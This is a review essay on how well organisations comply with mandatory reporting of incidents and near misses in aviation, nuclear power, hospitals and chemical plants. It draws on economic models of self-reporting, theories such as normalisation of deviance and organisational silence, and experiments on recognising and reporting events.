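# Compliance with mandatory reporting of unexpected events in safety-critical operations

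## What has to be reported, and the steps at which a report can fail

Mandatory event reporting requires organisations that run dangerous operations to record certain things that go wrong, or nearly go wrong, and report them to an outside authority. Airlines, nuclear power stations, hospitals and chemical plants have long had such duties, and California and New York have now placed similar ones on developers of the most capable AI models. The reports are meant to help prevent further events. For example, a regulator who learns that a valve has stuck at one plant can warn others that use the same type of valve. It is much less clear how well organisations comply. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, found no comprehensive overview of compliance, although regulators in nuclear energy, food processing and finance work with such rules.

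### Events and records

An unexpected event is one that an operation's plan or procedure did not provide for, whether or not it does harm. Etienne describes one at a French chemical plant. A power cut stopped the agitator in a process vessel, the reaction inside ran out of control, and the contents ended up in a catch tank built for such a case. A small amount of gas escaped.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter of Johnson's handbook on reporting systems, gives the example of a train driver who overshot a platform by one and a half coach lengths, perhaps because of contaminated rails, without causing damage or injury. Authorities define the term differently. French officials use it only when something stopped an imminent accident before it had any physical effect. If heat or pressure had minor consequences, they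 call the event an "incident". The runaway reaction therefore counts as an incident in France, though Etienne points out that it also had the character of a near miss.

A nonconformance report is a record that a part, task or result departs from what was specified. An inspector in a valve factory makes one by writing down that a wall measures thinner than the drawing allows, even though nothing has yet gone wrong in any plant. An internal record is an entry about an event in the organisation's own system, such as the line that the French plant's managers added to their registry of technical incidents. An external report goes to a regulator or other outside authority. For example, a reactor operator makes one by calling the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after an unplanned shutdown. An omission is a failure to make a record or report that a rule requires.

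Safety engineers usually justify the reporting of harmless events with a pyramid, in which a few disasters sit on top of many small events with the same causes. Johnson's chapter cites Bird's analysis of 1.5 million reported incidents, which found 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious or disabling injury. Some cases support the idea. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, reactors of similar design had had trouble with the same type of relief valve nine times, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Low Level Event and Near Miss Process for Nuclear Power Plants*. But the pyramid is less reliable than its popularity suggests, because different kinds of minor event can have different causes. Wright, whose study of confidential reports from Scottish railways the chapter summarises, found that technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses but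 only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts by staff, where remote organisational causes dominated. A system that collects one kind of minor event may therefore reveal little about another. Near misses are also hard to count. The US railroad regulator had no reliable way to calculate how many occurred on its own network.

### Why regulators depend on the people they regulate

Neighbours hear an explosion, but many unexpected events in hazardous plants produce, in Etienne's words, "neither loud bang nor smoke", and the inspector depends almost entirely on the firm to learn of them. Of the 135 chemical-industry events in the French national database for 2006, Etienne judged that 108 were very likely visible from outside, through a fire, a coloured river, dead fish or a call to the fire brigade. This may be because serious events tend to be visible, or because firms mostly report what outsiders would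 have found out anyway. It is not possible to tell which from the database alone.

Inspectors rely on managers, who in turn rely on individuals to report their own mistakes. A technician who closes the wrong valve and reopens it a minute later may be the only person who will ever know. The IAEA notes that often only the person who made a small error can see it, and that the information is lost if that person keeps quiet.

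### Four reporting duties

In European aviation, the duty to report falls first on individuals. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers "occurrences", meaning safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if not corrected. Pilots in command, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and several other groups must report occurrences that fall into listed categories and may pose a significant risk. They normally report to their own organisation, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event. The organisation then has another 72 hours to pass the details to the national authority or, if the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certified it, to EASA. If the organisation's analysis finds a safety risk, preliminary results are due within 30 days and final results, in principle, within three months. Estonia's air navigation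 service, EANS, repeated the 72-hour limit for pilots in its notice *ENR 1.14 Occurrences* (December 2025).

US nuclear law puts the duty to report on the company that holds the reactor licence, and its deadlines are far shorter. *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the company to notify the NRC's Operations Center within one hour of declaring an emergency. The company has four hours to report events such as a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications, and eight to report a seriously degraded safety barrier. eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* also requires a written report within 60 days of discovery for a largely overlapping list of events.

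Part 21, a separate set of rules, covers defects and extends to firms that supply safety-related parts. eCFR's *§ 21.21 Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives these firms 60 days from discovery, in most cases, to evaluate whether a deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. A firm that finds such a deviation must notify the NRC, so a nonconformance report can lead to an external report at this step. Part 53, the parallel rule for newer reactor designs, allows two days for the first notification once the responsible officer has the information (eCFR). Sections 50.72 and 50.73 date from 1983, and their deadlines were as described here in July 2026 but may change. The NRC has drafted an amendment to the non-emergency notifications, which its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* examines, and on 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader rewrite of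 its reactor rules.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) explains in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* that American hospitals must report certain types of patient harm to their state and to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS and the states set their own lists of events and deadlines, so a nurse or risk manager has to know which rules, if any, cover a given injury.

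The French reporting duty for hazardous plants was the most loosely worded. As Etienne quotes it from 2010, the owner had to report accidents and incidents likely to harm health, safety, the environment or certain other interests "at the earliest convenience", with no limit in hours, to the inspectorate for classified installations, which polices industrial hazards. Failure to report was a criminal offence with a minimum fine of €1,500. Officials held that the significance of an event's consequences had to be judged case by case, while the courts held that even an event without consequences had to be reported.

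### The reporting chain

A valid external report requires five steps. Someone notices the event, recognises that it must be reported, and enters it in the internal record. The organisation then sends a report on time and gives a truthful and complete account in it.

People can fail to notice an event for physical reasons. One pilot in Johnson's chapter landed with the wheels up because new noise-cancelling headsets had masked the warning horn. Three people who tried the headsets on the ground could not hear the horn at all. Nobody could overlook that landing, but if the crew had happened to lower the wheels a few seconds after the horn sounded, nobody would have known that they had missed an alarm.

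Recognizing a reportable event is harder than the wording of the rules suggests. Under § 50.72, a reactor operator need not report the failure of a single component as a loss of a safety function if redundant equipment in the same system was working and available. An engineer who finds a failed pump therefore has to establish whether the backup was working and available before knowing whether the law requires a call. People can also see signs of a problem without understanding what they mean. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, rust-coloured boron deposits kept clogging the radiation-monitor filters, and leakage was visible at the reactor vessel head. The IAEA found that the plant had not adequately evaluated these signs. By 2002, corrosion had left only a quarter-inch steel liner holding in the reactor coolant at that spot on the head.

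An inspector who checks only the dates on reports will miss events that an airline never recognised as reportable. According to EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, the 72-hour reporting period begins when someone in the organisation identifies the event as one that belongs in a mandatory report or, where the evidence comes from automatic data, when the analyst detects the event. An airline that never classifies an event as reportable is therefore never late in reporting it. According to EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, automatic flight-data monitoring as such is outside the Regulation. Together, the two texts seem to mean that a data trace becomes reportable only once a person has interpreted it as an occurrence.

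Maintenance staff tend not to record faults where repair is routine. The IAEA warns against "It broke and I've fixed it" thinking, in which staff regard finding and fixing faults as their job and see no point in filling out a form about it. Embarrassment and fear of ridicule also tend to keep technicians from recording faults they caused themselves.

The French plant is a clear example of failure to send. After the power cut, a software fault stopped the same agitator and the reaction ran away again. Managers entered both events in the internal registry and reported them to the American parent company, which sent a safety expert. They did not report either event to the state inspectorate.

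A report that arrives on time can still fail at the last step, description. Section 50.73 of the nuclear rules requires the cause of each failure, if known, how the staff discovered it, how long a failed safety train stayed out of service, and any earlier similar events at the plant that the operator knows of. Even if every sentence in it were true, a report that attributed a failure to a worn relay but left out two earlier failures of the same relay would be misleading about what matters most for prevention.

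The steps do not always come in this order. Many organisations collect events of every kind in one internal system and only afterwards decide which ones the law covers, as EASA's compliance guidance expects airlines to do. This makes no difference to the arithmetic. Take all the events that the law in fact requires an organisation to report, and let p₁ be the share that someone notices, p₂ the share of the noticed events that someone recognises as reportable, and so on, each share taken only among the events that passed every earlier step. The share that ends in a valid report is then

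P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If, for illustration, 90% of events pass each of the five steps, then of 1,000 reportable events, 900 remain after the first step, then 810, 729, 656 and finally 590. An organisation that does fairly well at each step therefore still properly reports only 59% of its events. The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each rate covers only the events that passed the earlier steps. Perfecting one step would raise the total only to 66%, and to reach 90%, every step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

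The formula also shows how an audit can mislead. Suppose an auditor compares a company's internal records with the reports it sent and finds that 95% of the reportable entries led to a timely and accurate report. That figure covers only the sending and description steps. If noticing, recognition and recording each work 80% of the time, the true share of reportable events is 49%, and about half of the events appear in neither the records nor the reports because they were never recorded. The rates will also differ by type of event. A fire is far more likely to be noticed, recognized and recorded than a brief loss of a backup system, so an average over both would be too low for fires and too high for backup losses.

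### Ignorance, misjudgement, neglect and concealment

A regulator cannot tell from a missing report alone what caused the failure, yet different causes need very different remedies. In cases of ignorance, people do not know that the event happened, which better instruments can help with, or do not know that a duty covers it, which training can help with. In cases of misjudgement, someone knows the event and the rule but wrongly concludes that the rule does not cover the event. Repeating the rule to that person achieves nothing, but clearer thresholds, worked examples and a second reader might help. European aviation law requires something like a second reader, in that each organisation must designate people to evaluate reports independently.

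Neglect occurs when someone knows that a report is due but does not get around to filing it. The obvious remedies are shorter forms, a named person responsible for the deadline, and feedback, since staff who never hear what became of their last report have little reason to write another. Concealment occurs when someone deliberately withholds the event or distorts the account. More training may only make concealment more skilful. An inspector needs evidence that does not come through the person concealing the event, and the organisation needs to remove the reasons for concealment.

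The standard attempt to remove the fear of punishment is just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report, while still punishing recklessness and concealment. Under the European Union's aviation regulation, states must not, subject to their criminal law, prosecute inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report, and employers must not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter disclosed. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or manifest, serious disregard of an obvious risk. Denmark offers some evidence that such protection matters. After a change of law allowed confidential, non-punitive reporting, reports of near misses between aircraft to the country's air traffic service rose within two years from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, according to the IAEA. Reporting requirements changed at the same time, so reduced fear of punishment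 may not account for the whole rise. Protection from blame also does not help when a technician never saw the event.

Real cases seldom have a single cause. Etienne could rule out ignorance at the French plant because the managers knew their legal duties in detail, and the director once corrected him about a recent one. Some staff took the two events as proof that the safety system worked, which looks like misjudgement. The safety manager said that reporting to the authorities was "not in our culture", since the parent company's standards required only internal reports, which is closer to neglect. The evidence does not fit a determined attempt to hide the events, because the inspectorate had access to the internal registry and the managers themselves told outside researchers what had happened. The safety manager did cite a possible motive for concealment, a sister plant where an inspector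 had halted production after a report, but that halt came after the two events. A heavier fine would probably have changed little, as Etienne found that fear of the penalty for not reporting had almost no influence compared with the other factors.

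## Theory: when an organisation has reason to report

A fine for not reporting can be far too small to influence a company, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a purely self-interested firm has had an event that the law obliges it to report. Reporting costs it an amount C, which covers lost production, the investigation and any sanction for the event itself. If the firm stays silent, the regulator finds out anyway with probability p, and the firm then pays C after all, plus a fine F for concealment. Silence therefore costs p(C + F) on average, and the firm reports only if

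C < p(C + F), or equivalently F > C(1 − p)/p.

Suppose C is €200,000. The fine must then exceed €200,000 if the regulator would discover half of such events, €3.8 million if it would discover 5%, and €19.8 million if it would discover 1%. The necessary fine rises steeply as events become harder to see from outside because it is proportional to the odds against discovery, (1 − p)/p, which are 1 to 1, 19 to 1 and 99 to 1 in these three cases.

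Actual fines can be much smaller. Etienne mentions a €2,000 fine that a French court imposed in 2007 for failure to report an oil spill from Total's La Mède refinery. With C at €200,000, a fine of that size would give the firm reason to report only if the chance of discovery were above 99%.

A harsher penalty for the event itself discourages reporting because it raises C. A firm that reports is certain to pay the increase, while a silent firm pays it only if someone finds out. If a legislature doubled C to €400,000 without changing the fine for concealment, a fine of €200,000 would no longer be enough to induce reporting at a 50% chance of discovery.

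Reporting can also bring benefits, which reduce C. Early notice of a toxic spill may limit the damage, and a firm may hope for gentler treatment later. Companies that disclosed violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seem to have done so partly to build trust and reduce scrutiny from inspectors, according to the studies that Etienne reviews.

### Lower sanctions for those who report

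A regulator can reduce the sanction for those who report instead of raising the fine for not reporting. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how far to reduce it. In their model, someone who admits a harmful act pays a sanction r. Someone who does not admit it is examined with probability p and pays a larger sanction s if the examiner finds the act. Violators report if r is no greater than ps. This is the condition above, with r = C and s = C + F.

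The best policy in the model sets r equal to ps. If concealment costs €1 million and the chance of an examination is 10%, the reporter should pay €100,000. The harmful act becomes no cheaper, because a firm considering it expects to pay €100,000 whether it plans to report or conceal it. But the regulator no longer has to examine the firms that report. If 200 firms out of 1,000 commit the act and report it, the regulator examines a tenth of the remaining 800, or 80 firms instead of 100. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger penalty. The result also holds for accidents, where a firm takes precautions and reports a discharge only when one occurs.

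However, handling reports costs money. Suppose an examination costs €10,000, processing a case costs €2,000, and the examination rate is 10%. Each report then saves an average of €1,000 in examinations but adds an average of €1,800 in processing, because the authority would otherwise never have opened nine out of ten of these cases. A discount for reporting may therefore not be worth offering for small and frequent violations.

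A bigger difficulty for dangerous plants is that the regulator controls only part of C, so leniency gives little incentive to report to a firm that mainly fears a shutdown. Suppose €150,000 of the €200,000 is lost production and investigation, and €50,000 is a sanction. If the regulator waives the sanction for firms that report, the fine for concealment at a 5% chance of discovery must still exceed €2.8 million to make reporting cheaper.

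Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people fail to report. The discount for reporting may be too small, and Kaplow and Shavell thought it often was. People may underestimate the risk of punishment or not know that they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. And some violators know that their own violation is unlikely to be discovered. This last reason matters for event reporting because a regulator who sets a single fine for failing to report, based on the average event, will set it too low for events that are easy to hide. A self-interested firm would then report a fire but not the brief loss of a backup system.

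### Why punishing what a firm finds discourages it from looking

Kaplow and Shavell's violators mostly know what they have done. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) considered firms that have to search for their own violations. One was the Coors Brewing Company, which discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department would never have known of the violations if Coors had not disclosed them, but it used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

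An internal review leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make it easier for the regulator to discover any violation the firm leaves unfixed. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical example, the regulator catches a violation 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not. Suppose the violation does €300,000 of harm and would cost €200,000 to fix. A fine of €1 million gives the right incentive to a firm that has found the violation, because the firm would expect to pay €300,000 if it left the violation alone and so prefers to fix it. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only €150,000. If it investigated, it would end up spending €200,000 on the repair, so it does better not to investigate, even if investigating is free. Society loses €100,000, less whatever the investigation would have cost.

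If the repair cost €500,000 instead, nobody would want the firm to make it, and investigating would only double the expected fine from €150,000 to €300,000. The ordinary fine therefore discourages investigation in both cases.

In principle, the solution is to impose heavier fines on firms that have not investigated. If the fine is €2 million for these firms and €1 million for those that have investigated, both expect to pay €300,000, so investigating no longer raises a firm's expected fine. But the regulator can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three indirect signs of its effort.

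One is how the regulator discovered the violation. Suppose incriminating documents turn up in 70% of cases against firms that investigated, but in only 20% of cases against firms that did not. The regulator can then charge €400,000 when it finds such documents and €2.4 million when it does not, and both kinds of firm again expect to pay €300,000. (The article prints the lower charge as one-third of the harm, but its equation balances only at one and one-third times the harm.) The charge is lower when the regulator finds documents because they are evidence that the firm investigated.

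Disclosure is another sign that a firm looks for its own violations, because it can only disclose what it has found. But a firm might disclose minor violations in the hope that inspectors will then leave the serious ones alone. Etienne notes that most violations companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy were minor. This does not prove that the companies were hiding worse ones, since the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm.

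The last proposal, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call "inverse negligence", is an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This rule punishes the firm for not knowing about the harm, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more severely if it knew and did nothing.

### A duty to report and a duty to look

A firm with a duty to report what it knows owes the regulator nothing until someone at the firm has noticed an event and recognised it as reportable. A duty to look requires the firm to test, monitor and evaluate, and makes failure to do so a violation in itself. European aviation law mostly follows the first pattern, because the 72-hour reporting period starts only once someone has identified the occurrence. The American nuclear rules on defective parts partly follow the second, because a supplier that discovers a deviation must evaluate whether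 it could create a substantial hazard.

The distinction matters most when penalties are high. If the law punishes only the concealment of known events, a firm can avoid the fine either by reporting or by remaining ignorant, and a larger fine makes both more attractive. A duty to look for events removes the second option, but it is difficult to enforce. Someone has to decide how much monitoring is enough, and the amount can be enormous. Occidental Petroleum, cited by Pfaff and Sanchirico, estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for escaping emissions in just four Texas facilities, which produced between 4 and 7 million pieces of data. A firm may also comply formally by running checks that it designed to find nothing.

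### Does immunity shelter the negligent?

Many American states tried to encourage firms to look for violations by protecting them from the consequences of finding any. Some created an audit privilege, which keeps a firm's audit documents out of legal proceedings. Others granted immunity from penalties for violations that firms reported and corrected. Environmental groups objected that this let polluters escape punishment. In theory they have a point, since a firm that can avoid any penalty by reporting a violation has less reason to prevent it. Kaplow and Shavell's discount avoids this problem only because a firm that reports still pays as much as a silent violator expects to pay.

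*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 US states between 1989 and 2003. Audit privilege was associated with emissions 15.7% below the sample average in one statistical model and 8.1% below it in another, while complete immunity was associated with emissions 11.7% or 4.5% above it. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution and that sweeping immunity raised it.

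This supports the environmental groups on complete immunity, but not on leniency in general. Of the 22 states with complete immunity, 20 also had privilege. If the two estimates can be added, emissions in the 20 states with both were still around 4% lower than they would have been with neither, so immunity seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of privilege. These estimates may be misleading, because states chose their own laws and facilities reported their own emissions. If immunity made firms more candid, reported emissions would rise even if pollution did not.

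### When nobody makes the calculation

The economic models explain much with few assumptions, including why small fines achieve little and why firms might report mainly what outsiders can see. Their main weakness is that they treat the firm as a single decision-maker that knows of an event and weighs the consequences of reporting it. Etienne points out that research on corporate compliance has moved well beyond this view, although proposals such as immunity still often rely on it. Three other theories start from what happens among the people inside the firm.

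Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people come to treat a repeated departure from a standard as normal. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found such damage after early flights, they analysed it and concluded that there was enough safety margin, and flights continued. They took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and came to compare new damage with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the design.

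In Vaughan's account, hardly anyone had to hide anything. The engineers recorded the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and, she argues, largely followed NASA's procedures. Such an organisation never compares C with p(C + F), because nobody thinks there is an event to report. Some staff at the French chemical plant may have come to see their two runaway reactions in a similar way.

The usual objection to Vaughan's theory is that it relies on hindsight. Every organisation tolerates some departures from its standards, and most end harmlessly. The fatal one is easy to pick out afterwards, but the theory does not tell an inspector in advance which one it will be. Managers may also have knowingly taken the risk to keep to the schedule. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and managers under schedule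 pressure overruled them. Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but argued that it worked through what people had already come to see as acceptable. It is difficult to tell from the record of a single disaster which explanation is right.

Just culture owes much of its influence to the British psychologist James Reason and his *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason argued that an organisation that punishes staff for errors loses its best source of information, the people who made them. But an organisation that punishes nothing loses the respect of its staff, who see reckless colleagues go unpunished. He therefore wanted a line between honest mistakes and recklessness that the workforce understands and accepts. One test he recommended is to ask whether another person with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation.

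Applying the reporting condition to a single employee strengthens the case for just culture. Suppose a technician expects to lose €2,000 in pay by admitting an error and sees a 5% chance that anyone will otherwise find out. To make admitting it worthwhile, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed €38,000, which few employers could impose on a technician. Removing the €2,000 loss is much easier. In this respect, just culture still relies on weighing gains and losses, but it focuses on the employee's calculation rather than the organisation's.

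It is harder to say who draws the line between an honest mistake and recklessness, and when. A technician has to decide whether to report before knowing how a manager or prosecutor will classify the act, and that may depend on how much harm followed. A lenient line can let careless people escape punishment by reporting, which is also the worry about immunity, while a strict one deters honest people from reporting. Just culture also does not change the firm's own C, so a technician may report freely to a manager who then decides that the plant cannot afford a stoppage.

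Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why withholding information becomes normal across a whole workforce. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces this to managers' fear of negative feedback, particularly from subordinates, and to many managers' unspoken beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers rarely ask for bad news and react badly when it comes. Employees then work out together what this means, often from second-hand information. If someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the cause, and a belief that speaking up is dangerous can spread, whether or not it is true. Managers who hear no complaints may take the silence for agreement.

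This explains how a problem can be common knowledge on the shop floor and unknown in the boardroom, which the other theories do not explain well. There is some evidence that people hold back. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. In later interviews, 85% of respondents had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work, but only 40 people were interviewed, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*.

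One objection is that silence of this kind is still a calculation. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, accept that silence may make sense for an employee who fears the manager's reaction. If so, the theory mainly explains where employees get their estimates of the risk of speaking, and why those estimates can be too high. A second objection is that most of this research concerns opinions and suggestions. Morrison's (2022) review of 158 papers, *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines voice as informal and discretionary communication upwards, and excludes whistleblowing to outsiders. Filling in a compulsory form about a stuck valve is a different act. An employee who would never criticise the boss's strategy might fill in the form without hesitation, or might fear it more because it leaves a record.

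### Where the predictions differ

If firms calculate, a larger fine for concealment should increase reporting, but only once it passes the threshold, and first among events that the regulator has a fair chance of finding. Raising a fine from €1,500 to €15,000 would change almost nothing in the €200,000 example, since the chance of discovery would still have to exceed 93%. A study that finds no effect from such an increase is therefore weak evidence that firms don't calculate. Under normalisation of deviance, even a very large fine will not make staff report faults they no longer see as faults. According to the theory of organisational silence, a larger fine could even reduce reporting, because managers with more to lose may react more sharply to bad news and so hear less of it.

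More inspection should also increase reporting by a calculating firm. Doubling the chance of discovery from 5% to 10% cuts the fine needed to make the firm report from €3.8 million to €1.8 million. Who the inspector is should not matter to such a firm if the chance of discovery stays the same. On Vaughan's account it matters a great deal, because a newcomer may notice something that the staff and their regular inspector both stopped noticing years ago. Rotating inspectors without adding visits would be one way to tell the theories apart. Regulators tend to visit the plants they already suspect, so comparing heavily and lightly inspected plants would not distinguish between the theories. Randomised inspections avoid this selection problem.

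Protection for reporters can mean waiving the firm's penalty or protecting individual employees. Waiving the penalty should bring in more reports from managers who weigh the consequences of reporting, though it may also make them less careful. If Reason is right, protecting employees should mainly increase internal reports of human error, and the number that reach the regulator may not change. Morrison and Milliken argue that once people distrust a system, it is extremely hard to restore their faith in it, so either policy should achieve little until staff have seen what happens to the first colleagues who rely on it.

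Clearer definitions should help most where people have misjudged an event or grown used to it. A rule that requires reports of "significant" damage to a seal relies on the judgement of engineers who may have come to regard damage as normal. Requiring a report of any measurable damage avoids this. Clearer definitions should do little where everyone recognises the problem but is afraid to mention it, or where a firm is knowingly hiding something, although they would remove the firm's excuse that the rule was vague.

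## Experiments on recognising, reporting and auditing

Researchers can measure whether inspections or training change behaviour by randomly choosing which firms to inspect or which doctors to train. No experiment has yet followed events through the whole reporting chain, but several have tested one or two of its steps.

### Judging a project that escaped failure by luck

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people recognise a near miss when they read about one. Participants, who included NASA staff and students, judged a fictional manager who had taken shortcuts while preparing an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or developed a problem after launch and was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful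 one and well above the one whose mission failed. They failed to recognise the near miss, and someone who mistakes a near miss for a success sees nothing to report.

In a second experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. They were told that a severe sandstorm was very likely and that driving through it carried a 40% risk of catastrophic wheel failure. Half were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In the version of the screen that Dillon and Tinsley published, this information is in a final paragraph that the other half did not see. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) reports that three quarters of those told about the earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

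Some of this difference could be sensible learning. Suppose a driver thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 40% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. After three safe crossings, the two possibilities are about equally likely, and the driver's overall estimate of the risk should fall from 33% to about 23%. But participants in both groups said they knew that the risk was 40%. Those who had heard of the earlier escapes apparently accepted the figure and felt more comfortable with it, much as Vaughan's engineers became comfortable with damaged seals. The experiment measured a decision to take a risk, so it bears only indirectly on reporting.

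A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took fewer precautions after an earlier escape if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The facts of an escape usually support both descriptions, so the wording of a reporting form may matter. Asking what prevented an injury, rather than only whether anyone was hurt, invites people to describe the event as a disaster that almost happened.

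Airlines show a similar pattern. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed the safety records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a Georgetown University news story about their work, airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. The study was observational, and airlines could have recognised the less obvious near misses without acting on them. Still, it is some evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

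In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and colleagues (2016) expected observers to notice more near misses in an organisation with a strong safety climate, meaning that its staff believe safety really comes first. Their evidence from NASA supported this, and also suggested that people recognise more near misses on projects that leaders present as important. The second finding is harder to interpret, because a mission that NASA's leaders call important probably also gets more engineers and closer checks, which could produce more reports even if nobody's judgement had improved. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) studied the messages, which an experimenter can vary while keeping the project the same. Sending a message is also much easier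 than changing a safety climate, though staff may stop believing the message if managers' actions contradict it.

### Training doctors to report drug reactions

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras et al., 2006) describes the best-known experiment on reporting itself. The researchers divided all National Health System doctors in northern Portugal into 15 clusters, each consisting of a main hospital and the clinics and smaller hospitals around it. They randomly assigned four clusters (1,388 doctors) to the training group and the other 11 (5,063 doctors) to the control group. Assigning whole clusters made it less likely that trained doctors would pass on what they had learned to colleagues in the control group.

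The training was a single one-hour session for 10 to 20 doctors, usually at a weekly staff meeting. The trainers explained what counts as an adverse drug reaction, how many patients these reactions harm, and why doctors fail to report them. They stressed that the form takes only five minutes to fill in, and handed out report forms and a card summarising the main points.

Before the training, doctors in the intervention group filed 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, and those in the control group filed 11.3. The training added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, which Figueiras and colleagues estimate as a tenfold increase (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5). The 1,388 doctors in the intervention group had together been filing 10 or 11 reports a year, and the training added roughly 125. Only 655 attended a session, so if attendees filed all the extra reports, that is about one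 more report a year for every five of them.

Most of the extra reports seem to have been informative. Reports in which the drug was probably or definitely the cause accounted for about 72% of the increase, and reports of previously unknown reactions also rose sharply. The training's effect was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months. Hospitals would therefore probably have to repeat the training at least once a year to keep the benefit.

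The trial tested recognition and filing together, because teaching doctors what counts as a reaction and how easy the form is may improve both. Figueiras and colleagues describe the reporting as voluntary, so the trial did not test compliance with an enforced duty. No one counted the reactions that patients actually had, so the share that doctors reported remains unknown. Reporting rose tenfold from a very low baseline, but the average doctor still filed only about one report every ten years after training, so many reactions could still have gone unreported.

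### How well the result holds up

Most later trials also found that training helps, but they suggest a smaller effect. In *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) combined five cluster-randomised trials and found that a training session with a reminder card and a report form tripled the number of reports (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). They rated the certainty of this evidence as low. The doctors and pharmacists knew they had received training, and the results varied widely between trials.

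The five trials are also less independent than they appear, because four of them used the same 15 Portuguese clusters. After the first two trials, one for doctors and one for pharmacists, the researchers randomised the four trained clusters again, this time to workshops or telephone interviews, and kept the 11 untrained clusters as controls. The later trials therefore compared people from areas that had already received training with people from areas with none. The combined total of 21,655 participants must also count many people twice. The fifth trial, reported in *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015), took place in Spain, so it is a more independent check.

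The format of training may affect how often people report. One of the Portuguese trials, *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal*, compared a telephone group of 261 pharmacists and a workshop group of 103 with 1,103 controls. A separate meta-analysis, *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*, found that workshops multiplied the odds of reporting by about 6.3. Telephone calls multiplied them by an estimated 2.6, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 8.7, so the calls may have had no effect. Letters and emails look weaker still. In two Swedish trials that Shalviri and colleagues reviewed, primary care units that received them filed 1.28 times as many reports as the others, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 3.91.

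*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* found a much larger effect. One randomly chosen medical centre received posters, lectures, online courses and reminders, while two others served as controls. The odds of reporting during the campaign were 74 times higher at the chosen centre, but the difference gradually shrank over the study. Only one centre received the campaign, so an energetic head of department there could have produced part of the difference.

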